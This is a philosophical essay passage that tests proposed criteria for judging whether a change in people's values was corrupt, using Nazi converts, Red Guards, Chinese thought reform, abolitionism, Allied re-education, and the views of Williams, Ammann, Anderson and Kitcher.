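Fear and habit explain only some of the approval. Koonz argues that many Nazis seriously followed a moral code. They condemned selfishness and admired sacrifice, but they thought they owed unselfishness and sacrifice only to the *Volk*, the ethnic German community. In a booklet for party speakers, the propagandist Joseph Goebbels wrote that a National Socialist's first commandment was to love Germany above all else, and his ethnic comrade as himself. This resembles the biblical command to love one's neighbour, but it covers only ethnic Germans.

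Koonz gives the example of Alfons Heck, a boy in the Hitler Youth. In 1940 he watched the Gestapo take away his best friend, Heinz, along with all the other Jews in his village. Heck thought it was a misfortune that Heinz was Jewish, but he did not think the police were doing wrong. As an adult, he recalled that he had accepted deportation as just.

Some converts later found their former selves strange. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments chief, used to pass crowds of forlorn people at a Berlin railway station and chose not to think about where they were going. He later wrote that he could hardly understand how deeply he had been rooted in the regime's principles, though he had a motive to sound puzzled, having spent twenty years in prison for his part in it. If asked in 1940, both Speer and Heck would probably have approved of what they had become, because they would have judged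 the change with the conscience it had altered.

Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) shows that this can happen even to someone who feels that something is wrong. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS and the concentration camps, told SS generals that most of them knew what it was to see a hundred corpses lying side by side, or a thousand. He praised them for sticking it out while remaining "decent fellows". Himmler himself suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor put down to an inner division. Bennett agrees, and thinks Himmler felt sympathy for his victims but sincerely believed it was his duty to overcome it.

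Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn has the opposite experience. Huck is helping Jim, a runaway slave, down the Mississippi, and he feels guilty because he thinks he is robbing Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in and feels "light as a feather". But when two men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't do it, and he says that Jim is white. He concludes that he is weak and wicked. Huck's principles don't change, so this isn't a change of values to score, but anyone who relied on Huck's verdict on himself would condemn the best thing he does. James Montmarquet thinks that protecting Jim was not praiseworthy because Huck didn't believe he ought to help him, but *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects that view.

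Both Himmler and Huck felt the clash between gut reaction and explicit reasoning that Wei Dai described as a human safeguard, but in Himmler's case it protected nobody. A tester might count people's sympathies as well as their principles when asking what they endorse, but sympathy can also mislead. In Bennett's example, a sick child screams and clings to his mother when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she followed her sympathy, she would keep hold of him. Bennett doesn't offer a neutral way to tell when sympathy misleads. By a bad morality he means only "a morality whose principles I deeply disapprove of", and he says he cannot prove that his own is better.

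### What the Red Guards regretted

The later version looks more promising for the Cultural Revolution, because some former Red Guards have publicly said they did wrong. The New York Review of Books describes several apologies. A man in Shandong bought a small advertisement in a magazine to say he had beaten and spat on teachers. An editor in Beijing wrote about beating a peasant who seemed to lack enthusiasm for Mao's ideas. A man in Jiangsu apologized for informing on his mother, whom the authorities executed.

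People admitted less in the most famous apologies. In 2013 Chen Xiaolu, a general's son, said he had led a Red Guard-style police unit and had failed to protect the teachers at his school when students humiliated and beat them. He said he spoke out partly because he feared such violence could return.

In January 2014 Song Binbin, also the child of a general, went back to the Beijing school where students had tortured Bian Zhongyun to death in August 1966. Song had been a student leader there. She bowed before a bust of Bian and read a statement of "eternal regret and sorrow". She said that she had tried and failed to disperse the girls. She also said that people who had sided with the moderates were being accused of following the wrong political line, and that she had followed those who were making errors because she was afraid for herself. She accepted responsibility for Bian's death because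 of this, but did not say that she had hit anyone.

Song's part in Bian's death is disputed. Wang Youqin, a former student at the school who has documented the victims of the period, accuses her of joining in the beating. The New York Review of Books says that nobody has credibly linked her to it. *Whodunnit?* (Weigelin-Schwiedrzik and Cui, 2016) translates Song's own account, in which she went to the sports ground twice that day and told students not to beat people. She said that she left each time thinking they would stop, and that she helped take Bian to hospital in the evening. As far as the two researchers know, Bian's widower never claimed that Song took part, but he called her apology false because the full truth about that day had not come out. Song and her classmates did not name the girls who did the beating.

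Song's apology is weak evidence for an endorsement test, whichever account is right. She regretted a failure of courage, and she maintained that she had opposed violence from the beginning. So by her own account, she never held the belief that the test is meant to evaluate. Chen's apology has a similar problem. Though he is much less famous, the man who spat on his teachers provides better evidence.

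After Song apologized, Maoists who had belonged to the rebel factions still defended the Cultural Revolution online. One blogger wrote that it was time to reverse the official verdict on it. Another acknowledged that Bian might have suffered extreme brutality, but blamed officials for diverting Mao's campaign from its proper targets. These writers endorsed Mao's aims but did not defend what the students did to Bian.

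It is hard to tell whether former Red Guards came to regret their actions through insight or because the regime changed. Many lost their faith while living in the countryside, when Mao was still alive, which suggests that they had learned something. Chen and Song weren't simply saying what the government wanted to hear, since censors shut down discussion of both apologies.

But Weigelin-Schwiedrzik and Cui show how closely people's memories follow what happened to them afterwards. The early Red Guards from leading families could often go on to political careers, while many of the rebels lost their positions after 1976 and never got them back. Song's circle came mostly from the families that did well, and the loyalists mostly from people who did badly. The researchers also think the timing of Song's apology was partly political, because a rival account that blamed the reformers and their children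 for the violence of 1966 was gaining support. A simpler reason is that the people involved had retired and had less to lose.

Memoirs raise a similar doubt. *Remembering in Memoirs* (Duan, 2021) compares four books by former Red Guards, two published in China and two in North America, and finds that the writers tend to build their stories around victims. The writers in China are vague about who the victims were and who was to blame, while the writers in North America identify their own generation as the victims. People who had lived through much the same events described them differently depending on where they were writing.

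Regret did not become general in Germany when the Nazi regime fell in 1945. More Germans called National Socialism a good idea in 1947 than in 1946, even though the occupying army was trying to persuade them otherwise. This suggests that a new government can't be relied on to make people regret their former values, though it can make regret safer to express.

### Williams's test

Someone who thinks endorsement is a good test can reply that none of this evidence counts, because none of these people were in a position to judge. A convert who believes lies about his neighbours, or doesn't know what won him over, may approve of his change without understanding it. On this view only informed endorsement matters, and endorsement before or after the change is a rough guide to it.

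The philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) gives a careful version of this idea in *Truth and Truthfulness*. He asks whether a group's members would give up one of their beliefs if they properly understood how they came to hold it. To test for value corruption, we can ask the same question about values people have newly adopted. The change passes if they would keep those values.

Williams did not think that a belief is suspect just because somebody's power lies behind it. Children learn geography in schools that they have to attend, and he wrote that much successful education is "a benign form of seduction". The trouble starts when a belief has nothing else to support it. He described how people at the bottom of a society might discover this:

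1. They believe that the society shares out power and advantages in a basically just way.
2. They notice that they believe this only because more powerful people trained them to.
3. They see that these instructors have the authority to teach it only if the system is just, so the system is vouching for itself.
4. They realise that the instructors would be likely to believe in their own authority whether or not the system was just.

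After the fourth step they have no reason left to accept what they learned. Pupils who ask the same questions about geography still have reason to accept it, because teachers have no obvious motive to teach it unless it is likely to be true, and because pupils learn roughly how they could find out about the world without the teacher.

The steps work well against the values that people gave up in the two approved cases. A Boston girl in 1880 might have learned from her father and her minister that politics belongs to men. If she asked why they should settle the question, the answer would be that men had the right to decide such things, which was the point in dispute. An enslaved man whose owner had taught him that slavery was God's will could reason in the same way. The new values do better under the same steps. An abolitionist who looked into where his convictions came from would find pamphlets,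 testimony and perhaps some pressure from his chapel, but he would not find that he held them only because someone had power over him. Both changes therefore pass the test.

It also gives a plausible answer for the Red Guards. They had learned whom to hate from a campaign that Mao started, and their hatred helped him destroy his rivals. Many of them later said he had used or misled them. This explanation is convenient for them, and the party leader Hu Yaobang offered it on their behalf as early as 1979, when he said they should be helped rather than condemned. But it is probably true of many of them.

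Williams's test gives different results for different Nazis. A boy like Alfons Heck, who absorbed his views under a dictatorship that gained from them, would have had good reason to drop them once he understood this. But the party that people joined in the 1920s was a fringe group with no schools or police. In 1934, hundreds of early members wrote accounts for the sociologist Theodore Abel of how they became Nazis, and many were proud of it. Nobody's power was their only reason for believing, so Williams's steps give them no reason to stop, and the test misses their change of values.

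Williams also wrote his steps for people who are worse off under an arrangement and want to know why they should accept it. A German who got a job because the state had dismissed a Jewish colleague had no such grievance and little reason to question the arrangement.

Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, raises a problem for Williams's theory of legitimate government that may help here. Aytac imagines people who accept a state's claim to rule because its power over others has become part of their own identity. The state doesn't coerce them, so Aytac thinks it would be wrong to say the state dominates them. Yet Williams's principle would discount their acceptance, because the state's power produced it. This may be a fault in a theory of legitimate government, but it looks more like an advantage in a test of value corruption, since the test would catch Germans whose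 belief in the regime grew out of pride in its power over other people. It still wouldn't catch those who believed in the regime before it had any power.

### Can anyone apply the test without assuming the answer?

Much depends on the word "properly", as Williams recognised. If people judge the origins of a belief using all their other current beliefs, almost anything will pass. Suppose someone tells a convinced Nazi in 1938 that he got his ideas about Jews from Nazi newspapers. He can answer that those were the newspapers that dared to print the truth. If the tester instead judges from an external point of view, the convert's own approval hardly affects the result. Williams's solution was to start from what people already believe and let them criticise it step by step. This fairly describes how some people have changed their minds, but it doesn't show how far the imagined Nazi would go in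 criticising his own beliefs.

Aytac writes that some critics think Williams's principle depends on moral assumptions. Others, including Aytac, think it detects a fault in reasoning, because a ruler who makes people accept his power and then cites their acceptance to justify it is arguing in a circle. On that reading, a tester could find the fault without first deciding whether the ruler was good or bad.

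I think this is partly right about circular reasoning, but it leaves a problem with deciding whether a belief has any other support.

A German boy who learned in 1948 that Nazism was evil may have learned it from a textbook that the American army had approved. The Americans had power over him and benefited if he believed it. He doesn't fail the test, because he had other reasons to believe it, such as photographs of the camps and the testimony of survivors. A pupil who was taught Nazism in 1938 would also have said that he had other reasons, and could have pointed to books on racial science, but those books were false, whereas the photographs were genuine.

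This suggests a way to apply the informed version without assuming the verdict. The tester leaves out moral claims and requires the person to know only facts that people could check whatever they thought of the change. Those facts would include who taught the new values, what the teachers gained, and whether the factual claims that came with the values were true.

A list like that helps somewhat in all four cases. Many Germans became Nazis believing in a Jewish conspiracy that did not exist. According to Song, students grew furious with Bian after hearing that she was a "false Party member", though she had been a Communist for 25 years. Massachusetts opponents of suffrage predicted that voting would destroy the family, which people could later check in the places where women voted. Defenders of slavery said that enslaved people were content, but the Jamaican revolt was evidence against this.

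But the corrected facts would not move everyone. Newton had seen the slave trade and carried on with it. Himmler knew what happened in the camps. Someone could give up every false belief about Jews and still hold that he owed nothing to anyone outside the *Volk*, which is a view about who matters, not a factual mistake. A tester who says he would abandon that view if fully informed is guessing, and may be tempted to assume that any well-informed person would agree with the tester. The Germans of 1947 knew far more about Nazism than they had in 1933, and about half still called it a good idea.

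## Does it help to ask what was done to the people who changed?

A process test is based on how people's values changed, not on what they think of the change. This helps with a convinced Nazi, because the tester doesn't have to guess what he would think if he knew more. She needs to know what other people did to him, which historians can often find out.

Nora Ammann's version of the test focuses most on the individual. She asks how far the person directed the change in their values, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it as it happened. She thinks it is confusing to ask whether the change itself was good, because the change alters the standard the person would use to answer.

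Ammann's examples are all about jazz, so whether a change is legitimate can't depend on whether the new value is good. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely, goes to more concerts and comes to love the music. He could have given up at any time. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. She may have gone to the first meetings freely, but after that she had little say in how she changed. Ammann calls Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate.

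Finley's case is harder. A video site's recommender system, the software that chooses what to show next, keeps offering Finley videos about jazz until Finley is obsessed. Finley never set out to like jazz, and the company running the system wanted to make money, which can mean exploiting people's compulsive habits. But nobody drugged or threatened Finley, and Ammann places the case somewhere between the other two.

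She offers this as a starting point, allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, and says she wants to try the idea on parenting and education. The four historical cases are well suited to this because so many of the people in them were children.

The test gives the expected answer for most adults in the two approved cases. John Newton took decades to turn against the slave trade, and nobody would have stopped him from returning to his earlier view. A Swiss man who voted against women's suffrage in 1959 and for it in 1971 had twelve years to reconsider.

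### Schoolchildren under the Nazis

A child in Nazi Germany had no such freedom. School was compulsory, and membership in the Hitler Youth eventually became compulsory too. The organization's official training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) looked for lasting effects of this teaching half a century later. It used a national survey that asked Germans seven questions about Jews in 1996 and 2006. The sample included only people whose parents and grandparents were German, about 5,300 of them in 264 towns and cities.

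Respondents counted as committed antisemites if they chose 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale for each of three claims: that Jews have too much influence in the world, that they are partly to blame for their own persecution, and that they exploit their status as victims. About 4 per cent of the whole sample met this standard. Among people born in the 1930s it was about 10 per cent, more than double the share among people born in the 1920s or the 1940s. The 1930s group were 6 to 15 years old when the war ended and 56 to 76 when they answered.

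People born in the 1920s had spent more years under Nazi teaching, so it is odd that they don't stand out in the same way. Their average views of Jews were more hostile than other people's, and the women were more likely to be committed antisemites, but the men were not. Voigtländer and Voth think that many of the most fanatical young men died in the war. Such men often volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the armed branch of the SS, which had very high losses. Fewer men born in the 1920s also survived in places with a record of antisemitic activity. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the results depend on who lived long enough to take part.

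The teaching worked much better in some places than in others. Parties whose only programme was hostility to Jews had stood for the German parliament from the 1890s. They never won much of the national vote, but got more than 40 per cent in some districts. The estimates imply that for every ten percentage points of the vote these parties had won before 1914, the share of committed antisemites is about four points higher among people born in the 1930s, and less than half a point higher among everyone else.

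One explanation is that people accept a message more readily when it agrees with what they already believe, or with what the adults around them believe. Another is that the Nazis made more effort in those places. To check this, the researchers looked at radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members per head in each town. None of these predicted where the generation's extra antisemitism was highest, so the researchers attribute most of it to schools and youth groups.

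That conclusion is less secure than the rest. Schools and youth groups taught the same things everywhere, so the survey has no Germans of the same age who escaped the teaching, and people born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, flight and the absence of fathers. But it is hard to see why bombing would make people hate Jews most in the towns where their grandparents had voted for antisemites. Indoctrination, helped by families, fits that pattern better. One former member of the Hitler Youth wrote that children like him "never had a chance" unless their parents were brave enough to resist.

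On Ammann's criterion these children's values are corrupt, which agrees with the modern verdict. They didn't choose the lessons, and they couldn't walk out.

### Adults who joined before 1933

Nobody had to become a Nazi in 1930. Germans could read newspapers that attacked the Nazi Party, and they had a dozen other parties to choose from.

Historians used to study the party's membership from small samples. Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026), in *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, used AI to read 16.3 million images of membership cards, which cover about 11 million people, nearly everyone who ever joined. By late 1932 the party had about 850,000 members. Early members who had second thoughts could leave. In mid-1931, when departures peaked, the party lost about 3,800 members a month, although that figure includes expulsions and deaths.

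Most members joined later, in two sudden waves. The first came in the spring of 1933, after the March election made it clear that Hitler would stay in power. On 1 May the party stopped admitting most applicants, officially to keep out opportunists, and the second wave came when it partly lifted the ban in 1937. The early members were mostly middle-class men, but later recruits looked more and more like the rest of the population. In Harvard Gazette's *Who joined the Nazi Party*, Matthias Weigand, one of the researchers, compares this to a riot, in which the first person to throw a stone is always a radical but the last may not be.

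Membership doesn't prove what someone believed, but early joiners are better evidence of sincere belief than people who joined in 1933, because they had less to gain by pretending.

Some of them explained themselves in the autobiographies they wrote for Theodore Abel in 1934. According to the Hoover Institution, which holds the papers, Abel had failed to make personal contact with Hitler's followers. So he offered 400 marks of his own money for the best life story by someone who had joined before 1933. Party offices and newspapers carried the announcement, and 683 people sent him manuscripts.

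Bosshart and colleagues had a language model read 580 of these and note each reason that the writer gave for joining:

| Reason for joining | Share of writers |
|---|---|
| National renewal and order | 63% |
| Social belonging | 53% |
| Opposition to communism | 49% |
| Economic hardship | 29% |
| Antisemitism | 26% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because most writers gave at least two reasons. The three-quarters who weren't counted under antisemitism may still have been antisemites, because the model counted it only if the writer said that it had led him to join. A lifelong antisemite who joined because he feared communists would appear under communism alone. The writers had also chosen to enter a contest that the party advertised while it ruled the country, so they had good reason to describe motives that it would like. The researchers treat the figures as a sign of how varied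 people's motives were, and don't claim that they hold for the whole membership. The figures don't cover people who joined in 1933 or 1937.

Even so, nothing in these facts clearly makes the early joiners fail the test. They went to meetings because they wanted to, they had heard the other side, and they could leave. Like Daniel, many of them felt drawn to something and went to find out more. The test therefore wrongly counts their change as legitimate.

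A defender of the test could say that the party's social life did more to these people than it seems. A man who joins for company and a sense of order hears every week that the Jews ruined Germany, and after two years he believes it. Because he never set out to believe it, he is more like Finley than like Daniel. The membership cards give this some support. After one person joined, several others in the same village, workplace or family (identified by shared surnames) usually joined within about five years. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove people were copying each other, because the same local events may have led them all to join.

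But if wanting to belong makes a change in values suspect, abolitionists' changes are suspect too. Quakers who traded in slaves risked expulsion, and some petitioners probably signed to please others in their chapel. A stricter test for social pressure will correctly flag more Nazis, but it will also wrongly flag many people who helped end slavery.

The defender could also point out that the party lied to its recruits. Deceiving people is doing something to them, so a process test can reasonably count it. The test would then cover recruits who trusted leaders who knew the stories were false, but not those who heard the same stories from friends who sincerely believed them. There must have been many of the latter in a movement that grew through villages and families.

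### How thought reform worked

The process test works much better on the methods that China's Communists used on educated people after they took power in 1949. They called the programme by a name that translates as "thought reform" or "thought remolding", and the English word "brainwashing" comes from this programme. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, by the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961), is based on interviews in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 with 25 Westerners who had been through the programme in Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese, most of whom had been through it in universities. Hu Ping (2012), who wrote *The Thought Remolding Campaign of the Chinese Communist Party-state*, lived under it himself.

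Lifton interviewed a former student leader who had worked with the Communist underground and voluntarily entered a "revolutionary university" near Beijing. The staff put students into groups of ten and left them alone for the first two weeks to get to know each other. The students talked happily about their families, disappointments and hopes. He remembered feeling that he was on his way to a new life.

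Then the lectures began. The first lasted more than five hours, and the groups spent almost all day, every day, discussing what they had heard. Hu Ping thinks that simply attending this kind of study had an effect, and compares it to lending somebody a dollar, which makes it harder to refuse him ten. People who attended seemed to accept that the Party was the teacher and they were the pupils, and each could see everyone else accepting it.

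After a few weeks the discussions turned from Marxism to the students themselves. Each had to write a "thought summary" and read it to the group, and the others criticised it. What they had freely told each other in the first two weeks became evidence against them. Some of the quieter students turned out to be Party members who had been reporting on the rest. The usual charge was "individualism", which covered any preference for one's own inclinations over the Party's path. The student leader hated having to report on his group every day, but he could not quite dismiss the staff's claim that he was helping people.

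People changed partly out of fear. The university held mass meetings in front of 3,000 students. One man confessed to lurid crimes and thanked the government for making him new. Another, who had refused to change, had to listen while teachers and classmates denounced him. Hu Ping stresses that the Party made people join in such scenes rather than just watch. Afterwards they looked for reasons why they had been right, since nobody likes to think he attacked an innocent man out of cowardice, and so what they had been forced to do came to feel voluntary.

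The person under attack also became isolated, usually without being locked up. Hu Ping thinks this was worse than solitary confinement, because a prisoner alone in a cell can tell himself that his friends are still on his side. That is much harder to believe for someone who eats and works among people who ignore him, and whose wife and children may want to break with him.

The prisons used more violence, but they also used kindness. A priest told Lifton that, after a period of harsh treatment, he was brought before the judges on Christmas Day in a sunny room, with tea, cigarettes and friendly faces. The judges said they regretted how he had suffered and that a really good confession would settle his case. Lifton found that this sort of relief, coming just as prisoners were about to break down, made them want to help the people reforming them.

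At the end of the university course, each student wrote a history of his life and thoughts, starting two generations back. The history had to include a denunciation of his father. He could not graduate until it was approved, and it then stayed in his personal file for the rest of his career. While the student leader was trying to avoid writing the denunciation, he learned that a crowd had publicly denounced his father during the land reform campaign and that the authorities had imprisoned him for a time.

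The student leader estimated that as many as a third of the students showed signs of strain such as sleeplessness and stomach trouble. One killed himself, and two went to mental hospitals. The student leader came to hate the Communists and hid it. His case doesn't show that thought reform usually failed, because Lifton's Chinese subjects had all left for Hong Kong, and people it had worked on were more likely to stay. He also remembered that many of the youngest students threw themselves into it with something like ecstasy.

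This resembles what happened in Elsa's cult, but on the scale of a country, and by Ammann's criterion we can condemn it without deciding whether communism is true. Hu Ping adds a point that her criterion leaves out. He says that people who change their minds in the ordinary way use their own sense of right and wrong throughout, whereas thought remolding required people to begin by admitting that their own judgement was wrong and the Party's was right. He compares them to a pupil whose teacher can never be mistaken, so that the pupil's failure to find the error in his sum is taken as proof of how serious the error is.

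He once saw an extreme case of this. Early in the Cultural Revolution he lent a classmate an essay against the slogan that a reactionary's son must be a scoundrel. Both of them came from families with a bad class label, so he expected the classmate to like it. The classmate called it "a big poisonous weed". Years later the classmate explained that he had found the essay entirely convincing, and had concluded that it must be wrong because he knew his own thinking was unsound. Nobody was forcing him to condemn the essay, and he could have changed his position at any time if he had still trusted his own judgement.

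### The Red Guards

Most Red Guards were too young to have been through a revolutionary university, and Lifton's interviews took place more than ten years before their movement began. In a preface added in 1989, Lifton described the Cultural Revolution as a fierce return of the same pattern. But children experienced it in a milder form, through songs, lessons and oaths, and a song about Chairman Mao may not count as something done to a child in the way that a mass denunciation does.

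Jung Chang (2026), in *“I Swear to Chairman Mao!” On Becoming a Red Guard*, recalls joining the Red Guards when she was 14, at the best school in Chengdu. They had turned her down at first because they thought her too soft-hearted. She had grown up thinking of Mao as a god. In the summer of 1966, she saw Red Guards wreck the school's old temple and force a philosophy teacher to beg for mercy. She heard that the elderly gardener, whom she had liked talking to, had died after a beating. One evening a girl of 17 from a "black" family threw herself out of a window. Chang was frightened and disgusted, and pretended to be ill so she could stay at home.

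On 1 October the school let in everyone who was left, and she put on the red armband. By then the authorities had detained her father, who had written to Mao asking him to stop the violence. She writes that it still never occurred to her to refuse, because following Mao's orders was as natural as eating or breathing. Two weeks later she left with some friends on a long trip to see Mao in Beijing.

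Chang wrote this account sixty years later, when she had long been a fierce critic of Mao. She doesn't claim to have been a zealot, and the cruelty repelled her from the start. She is therefore a poor example of a convert, but her case shows a weakness in Ammann's criterion. She could stop in the simplest sense, since she stayed away for weeks and nobody forced her to return, yet it didn't occur to her that she might refuse. She would pass a test that asked only whether she could have stopped, and would fail if it also asked whether she directed what was happening.

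For the real zealots, the test's result depends on when the process is taken to have begun. If the tester starts in May 1966, she finds teenagers who founded their own organisation, chose their own victims and had more freedom than Chinese schoolchildren had ever known. They pass, and the test misses one of the clearest cases of corruption. If she starts with their first year at school, she finds children whose teachers had never let them hear a doubt about Mao, and they fail. That result agrees with the modern verdict, but Chang and the boys who wrecked the temple had much the same schooling, so schooling can't be the whole explanation. A tester who goes back to childhood for the Red Guards also has to do so for everybody else.

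### Children raised to hate slavery

Abolitionists taught their children too. In 1826 the English writer Amelia Opie published *The Black Man's Lament*, a poem for children about how enslaved people make sugar. A girl growing up in a Quaker family then might have heard about the cruelty of slavery at home, at meeting and at school, long before she was old enough to judge for herself. She didn't direct any of this and could not have stopped it. A criterion that flagged what happened to Alfons Heck in the Hitler Youth for these reasons alone would also wrongly flag her upbringing and nearly everything children learn about slavery at school today.

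If the test applied only to changes in existing values, it would exclude the Quaker girl, who had none before her parents gave her some. But it would also exclude a boy who started school in 1935 and learned to despise Jews before he had any other opinion of them. The test would then fail on the generation of the 1930s, where it has given its best result so far.

A better reply is to use Hu Ping's distinction and look at whether the teaching leaves a child able to revise its values. Chang's school made that unthinkable, but the Quaker girl's parents gave her the means to do it. She could ask why slavery was wrong and get an answer about whips and stolen children, which she could check when she was older. As an adult she could read what the planters said in their own defence, and leave the Quakers if they persuaded her.

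This separates the two cases without first deciding that slavery is wrong. It works less well for individual families. Many abolitionist parents must have told their children that slavery was a sin and left it at that. Hu Ping reports that some educators even advise parents to give young children more orders and fewer explanations, because an explanation invites an argument. Almost nobody today would say that a man who learned to hate slavery this way, and never wondered whether he was right, has corrupt values.

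Voigtländer and Voth's findings make the difficulty worse, because they suggest that schools' teaching is most effective where the surrounding community already agrees with it. Abolitionist teaching, then, presumably worked best on children who heard the same thing from everyone they knew. These children had the least chance to think otherwise, and they do worst on the test.

### Re-educating the Germans

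In August 1945 the Allies agreed at Potsdam to control German education to remove Nazi doctrines and make room for democratic ideas. In the western zones they dismissed teachers who had been active Nazis, withdrew Nazi textbooks and decided who could publish a newspaper. Many adults had to answer 131 questions about their past before they could keep or get a job. Earlier, in April 1945, American soldiers had marched about a thousand citizens of Weimar through the nearby concentration camp at Buchenwald to show them what was there.

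Most people today approve of what the Allies were trying to do. But the purpose of this programme was to change the Germans' values, and they did not choose it and could not stop it. If it changed anyone's values, Ammann's criterion counts heavily against that change.

Perhaps it succeeded with very few people, as the American surveys of 1947 and the later data suggest. Most people born in the 1930s spent some of their school years under the new system, yet they still stood out for their antisemitism fifty years later. In the Harvard Gazette, Luis Bosshart suggests that former party members fell in with democracy after 1945 for much the same reason that many had fallen in with the Nazis, because people lose out by being out of step with a regime that looks likely to last. On this view, the occupation changed how people behaved, and their values changed later, as Germans held their own trials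 and argued with their parents, or as younger people took their place. Those later changes were much freer, so they can pass the test.

This defence is probably right about many older Germans, but it is less convincing about those who started school after the war, among whom committed antisemitism was much rarer. They may have been spared Nazi lessons, or they may have learned from the new ones. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, but in either case the occupiers had decided what would be in the schoolbooks.

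Another defence is that the Allies used much less pressure than the Chinese. Lifton distinguishes four ways of trying to change someone:

- coercion, which threatens him if he doesn't change
- exhortation, which tells him that a good person would
- therapy, which offers relief from something that is making him ill
- realization, which gives him new ideas so that he can make more of his abilities

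Thought reform used all four but relied mainly on the first two. The Allies threatened people's jobs and preached at them a good deal, but a German could sit through a film about the camps, go home and say nothing. He could even tell an American interviewer that Nazism had been a good idea. Chinese people could do neither. When the Communists got the scholar Hu Shi's son to denounce him, Hu Shi, who was living abroad, remarked that people in China didn't even have the freedom to remain silent. Since Ammann allows for degrees, a tester could place German re-education near Finley's case and a long way from Elsa's. This makes the false alarm less serious but doesn't remove it.

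A bolder defence is that force can be legitimate when it gives people back the ability to direct their own lives. If Elsa's brother drags her out of the cult and keeps her away until the drugs wear off, he overrides her wishes, but few people would say he has corrupted her. The Allies could say they did something similar for Germany, where the Nazis had censored opposing views for twelve years.

But the Chinese Communists said the same. They told students that their class background had poisoned them, and Mao described thought reform as curing a patient. Anyone can call his own programme a cure, so the tester needs another way to tell whether it is one. The most promising is to look at what people could do afterwards. By the end of 1949, West Germans had an elected government and could complain freely about the occupation. The Chinese student's confession followed him from job to job. West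 German law did restrict praise of Nazi rule, but one can still see the difference without taking a view on Nazism or communism.

But this evidence only becomes available later. Someone applying the test in 1946 would have had to trust the Allies' promise to eventually let the Germans decide for themselves. The Chinese students also seemed free in their first two weeks, when everybody was friendly and nobody was watching.

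Ammann herself would accept some false alarms of this kind. She says her criterion would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out, and she thinks giving up the criterion would risk much worse. Someone who follows her can hold that the Allies were right to re-educate the Germans, and also that the test correctly classes their methods as illegitimate. That is a reasonable position, but it means that a change can be illegitimate and still good, so calling a change illegitimate doesn't settle whether anybody should have prevented it.

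## Does it help to ask whether opponents could answer back?

A Quaker girl whose parents told her that slavery was a sin, without explaining why, still grew up in a country where planters defended slavery in print and sat in Parliament. If her parents had been wrong, somebody could have said so in public. A boy who joined the Hitler Youth in 1936 had no such protection, because the people who would have contradicted his teachers were abroad, in camps or keeping quiet.

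A process test can therefore look at a whole society instead of one child's upbringing. On this version, a change of values is trustworthy if people could oppose it openly, those it affected took part in the argument, and people tried the new values and could report how it went. Applying the test requires knowing what newspapers could print and who went to prison for speaking.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has developed an account of this kind, largely by studying the end of slavery. In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), she explains that she wants to find signs of progress in how moral beliefs changed "without just begging the question in favor of our current beliefs". A test of value corruption also has to avoid assuming that our current beliefs are right.

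### How power distorts moral beliefs

Anderson starts by arguing that people who can make others obey them easily confuse what they want with what is right, because nobody forces them to notice the difference. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes American slaveholders who wrote many volumes claiming that enslaved people were happier than wage workers in the North. Many slaveholders sincerely believed they were doing the right thing.

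Power can mislead well-meaning people too. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once, but he wanted most enslaved people to wait decades for their freedom. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Tam gives Anderson's explanation. Condorcet accepted that slavery violated universal human rights, but he imagined that people freed all at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. He was far more privileged than the enslaved people he was writing about and had no contact with them.

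Better arguments would not have helped Condorcet much, since his principles were sound and he was wrong about what freed people would do. Powerful people can also argue for years without giving anything up. Anderson gives the example of white Southerners in the civil rights era who were happy to hold endless talks that led to nothing.

She thinks the correction has to come from the people who live under the rule, through what she calls contention: they petition, strike, refuse orders or run away, which makes it hard for the powerful to carry on as before. Contention also gives everyone else information. Enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south to become enslaved. This is much better evidence about whether enslaved people were content than anything a slaveholder wrote.

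Finally, a society can try a new rule and see whether people can live with it. Anderson, following the philosopher John Dewey, calls this an experiment in living. She compares her methods to the double-blind trials that stop medical researchers from seeing what they hope to see. A trial can still give the wrong answer, and she claims only that beliefs that have survived these methods deserve more confidence than beliefs that haven't.

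Anderson doesn't trust every mass movement, and suggests asking whether a movement is "speaking truth to power". Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, also treats social movements as a kind of moral inquiry, and observes that regressive ones often begin as a backlash and feed on panic and fear. Neither description much helps a tester who hasn't yet decided which side is right. The Nazis said they were telling the truth to bankers and to the victors of the First World War, and planters thought the abolitionists were spreading panic.

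### Kitcher's ideal conversation

Philip Kitcher, another philosopher who draws on Dewey, bases his version on conversation. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he thinks people invented morality to make up for their limited sympathy with one another. In his view, they make moral progress when they solve the problems their moral rules are causing, rather than by discovering existing truths.

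For Kitcher, a problem exists when somebody resents what the rules allow. The right way to deal with it is a conversation in which everyone affected takes part, has the best factual information, and treats the others as equals and with sympathy. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* sets out these conditions. Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, a review of Kitcher's book, lists eleven principles that spell this out. Under one of them, a change counts as progress if people would keep it through an endless series of such conversations.

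This is harder to apply than Anderson's account. A tester can find out whether a newspaper was free to print an objection, but she has to guess what a Jamaican planter and the people he owned would have agreed on if they had met as equals, because they never did. She had to guess in the same way when she asked what a fully informed Nazi would think of his own conversion.

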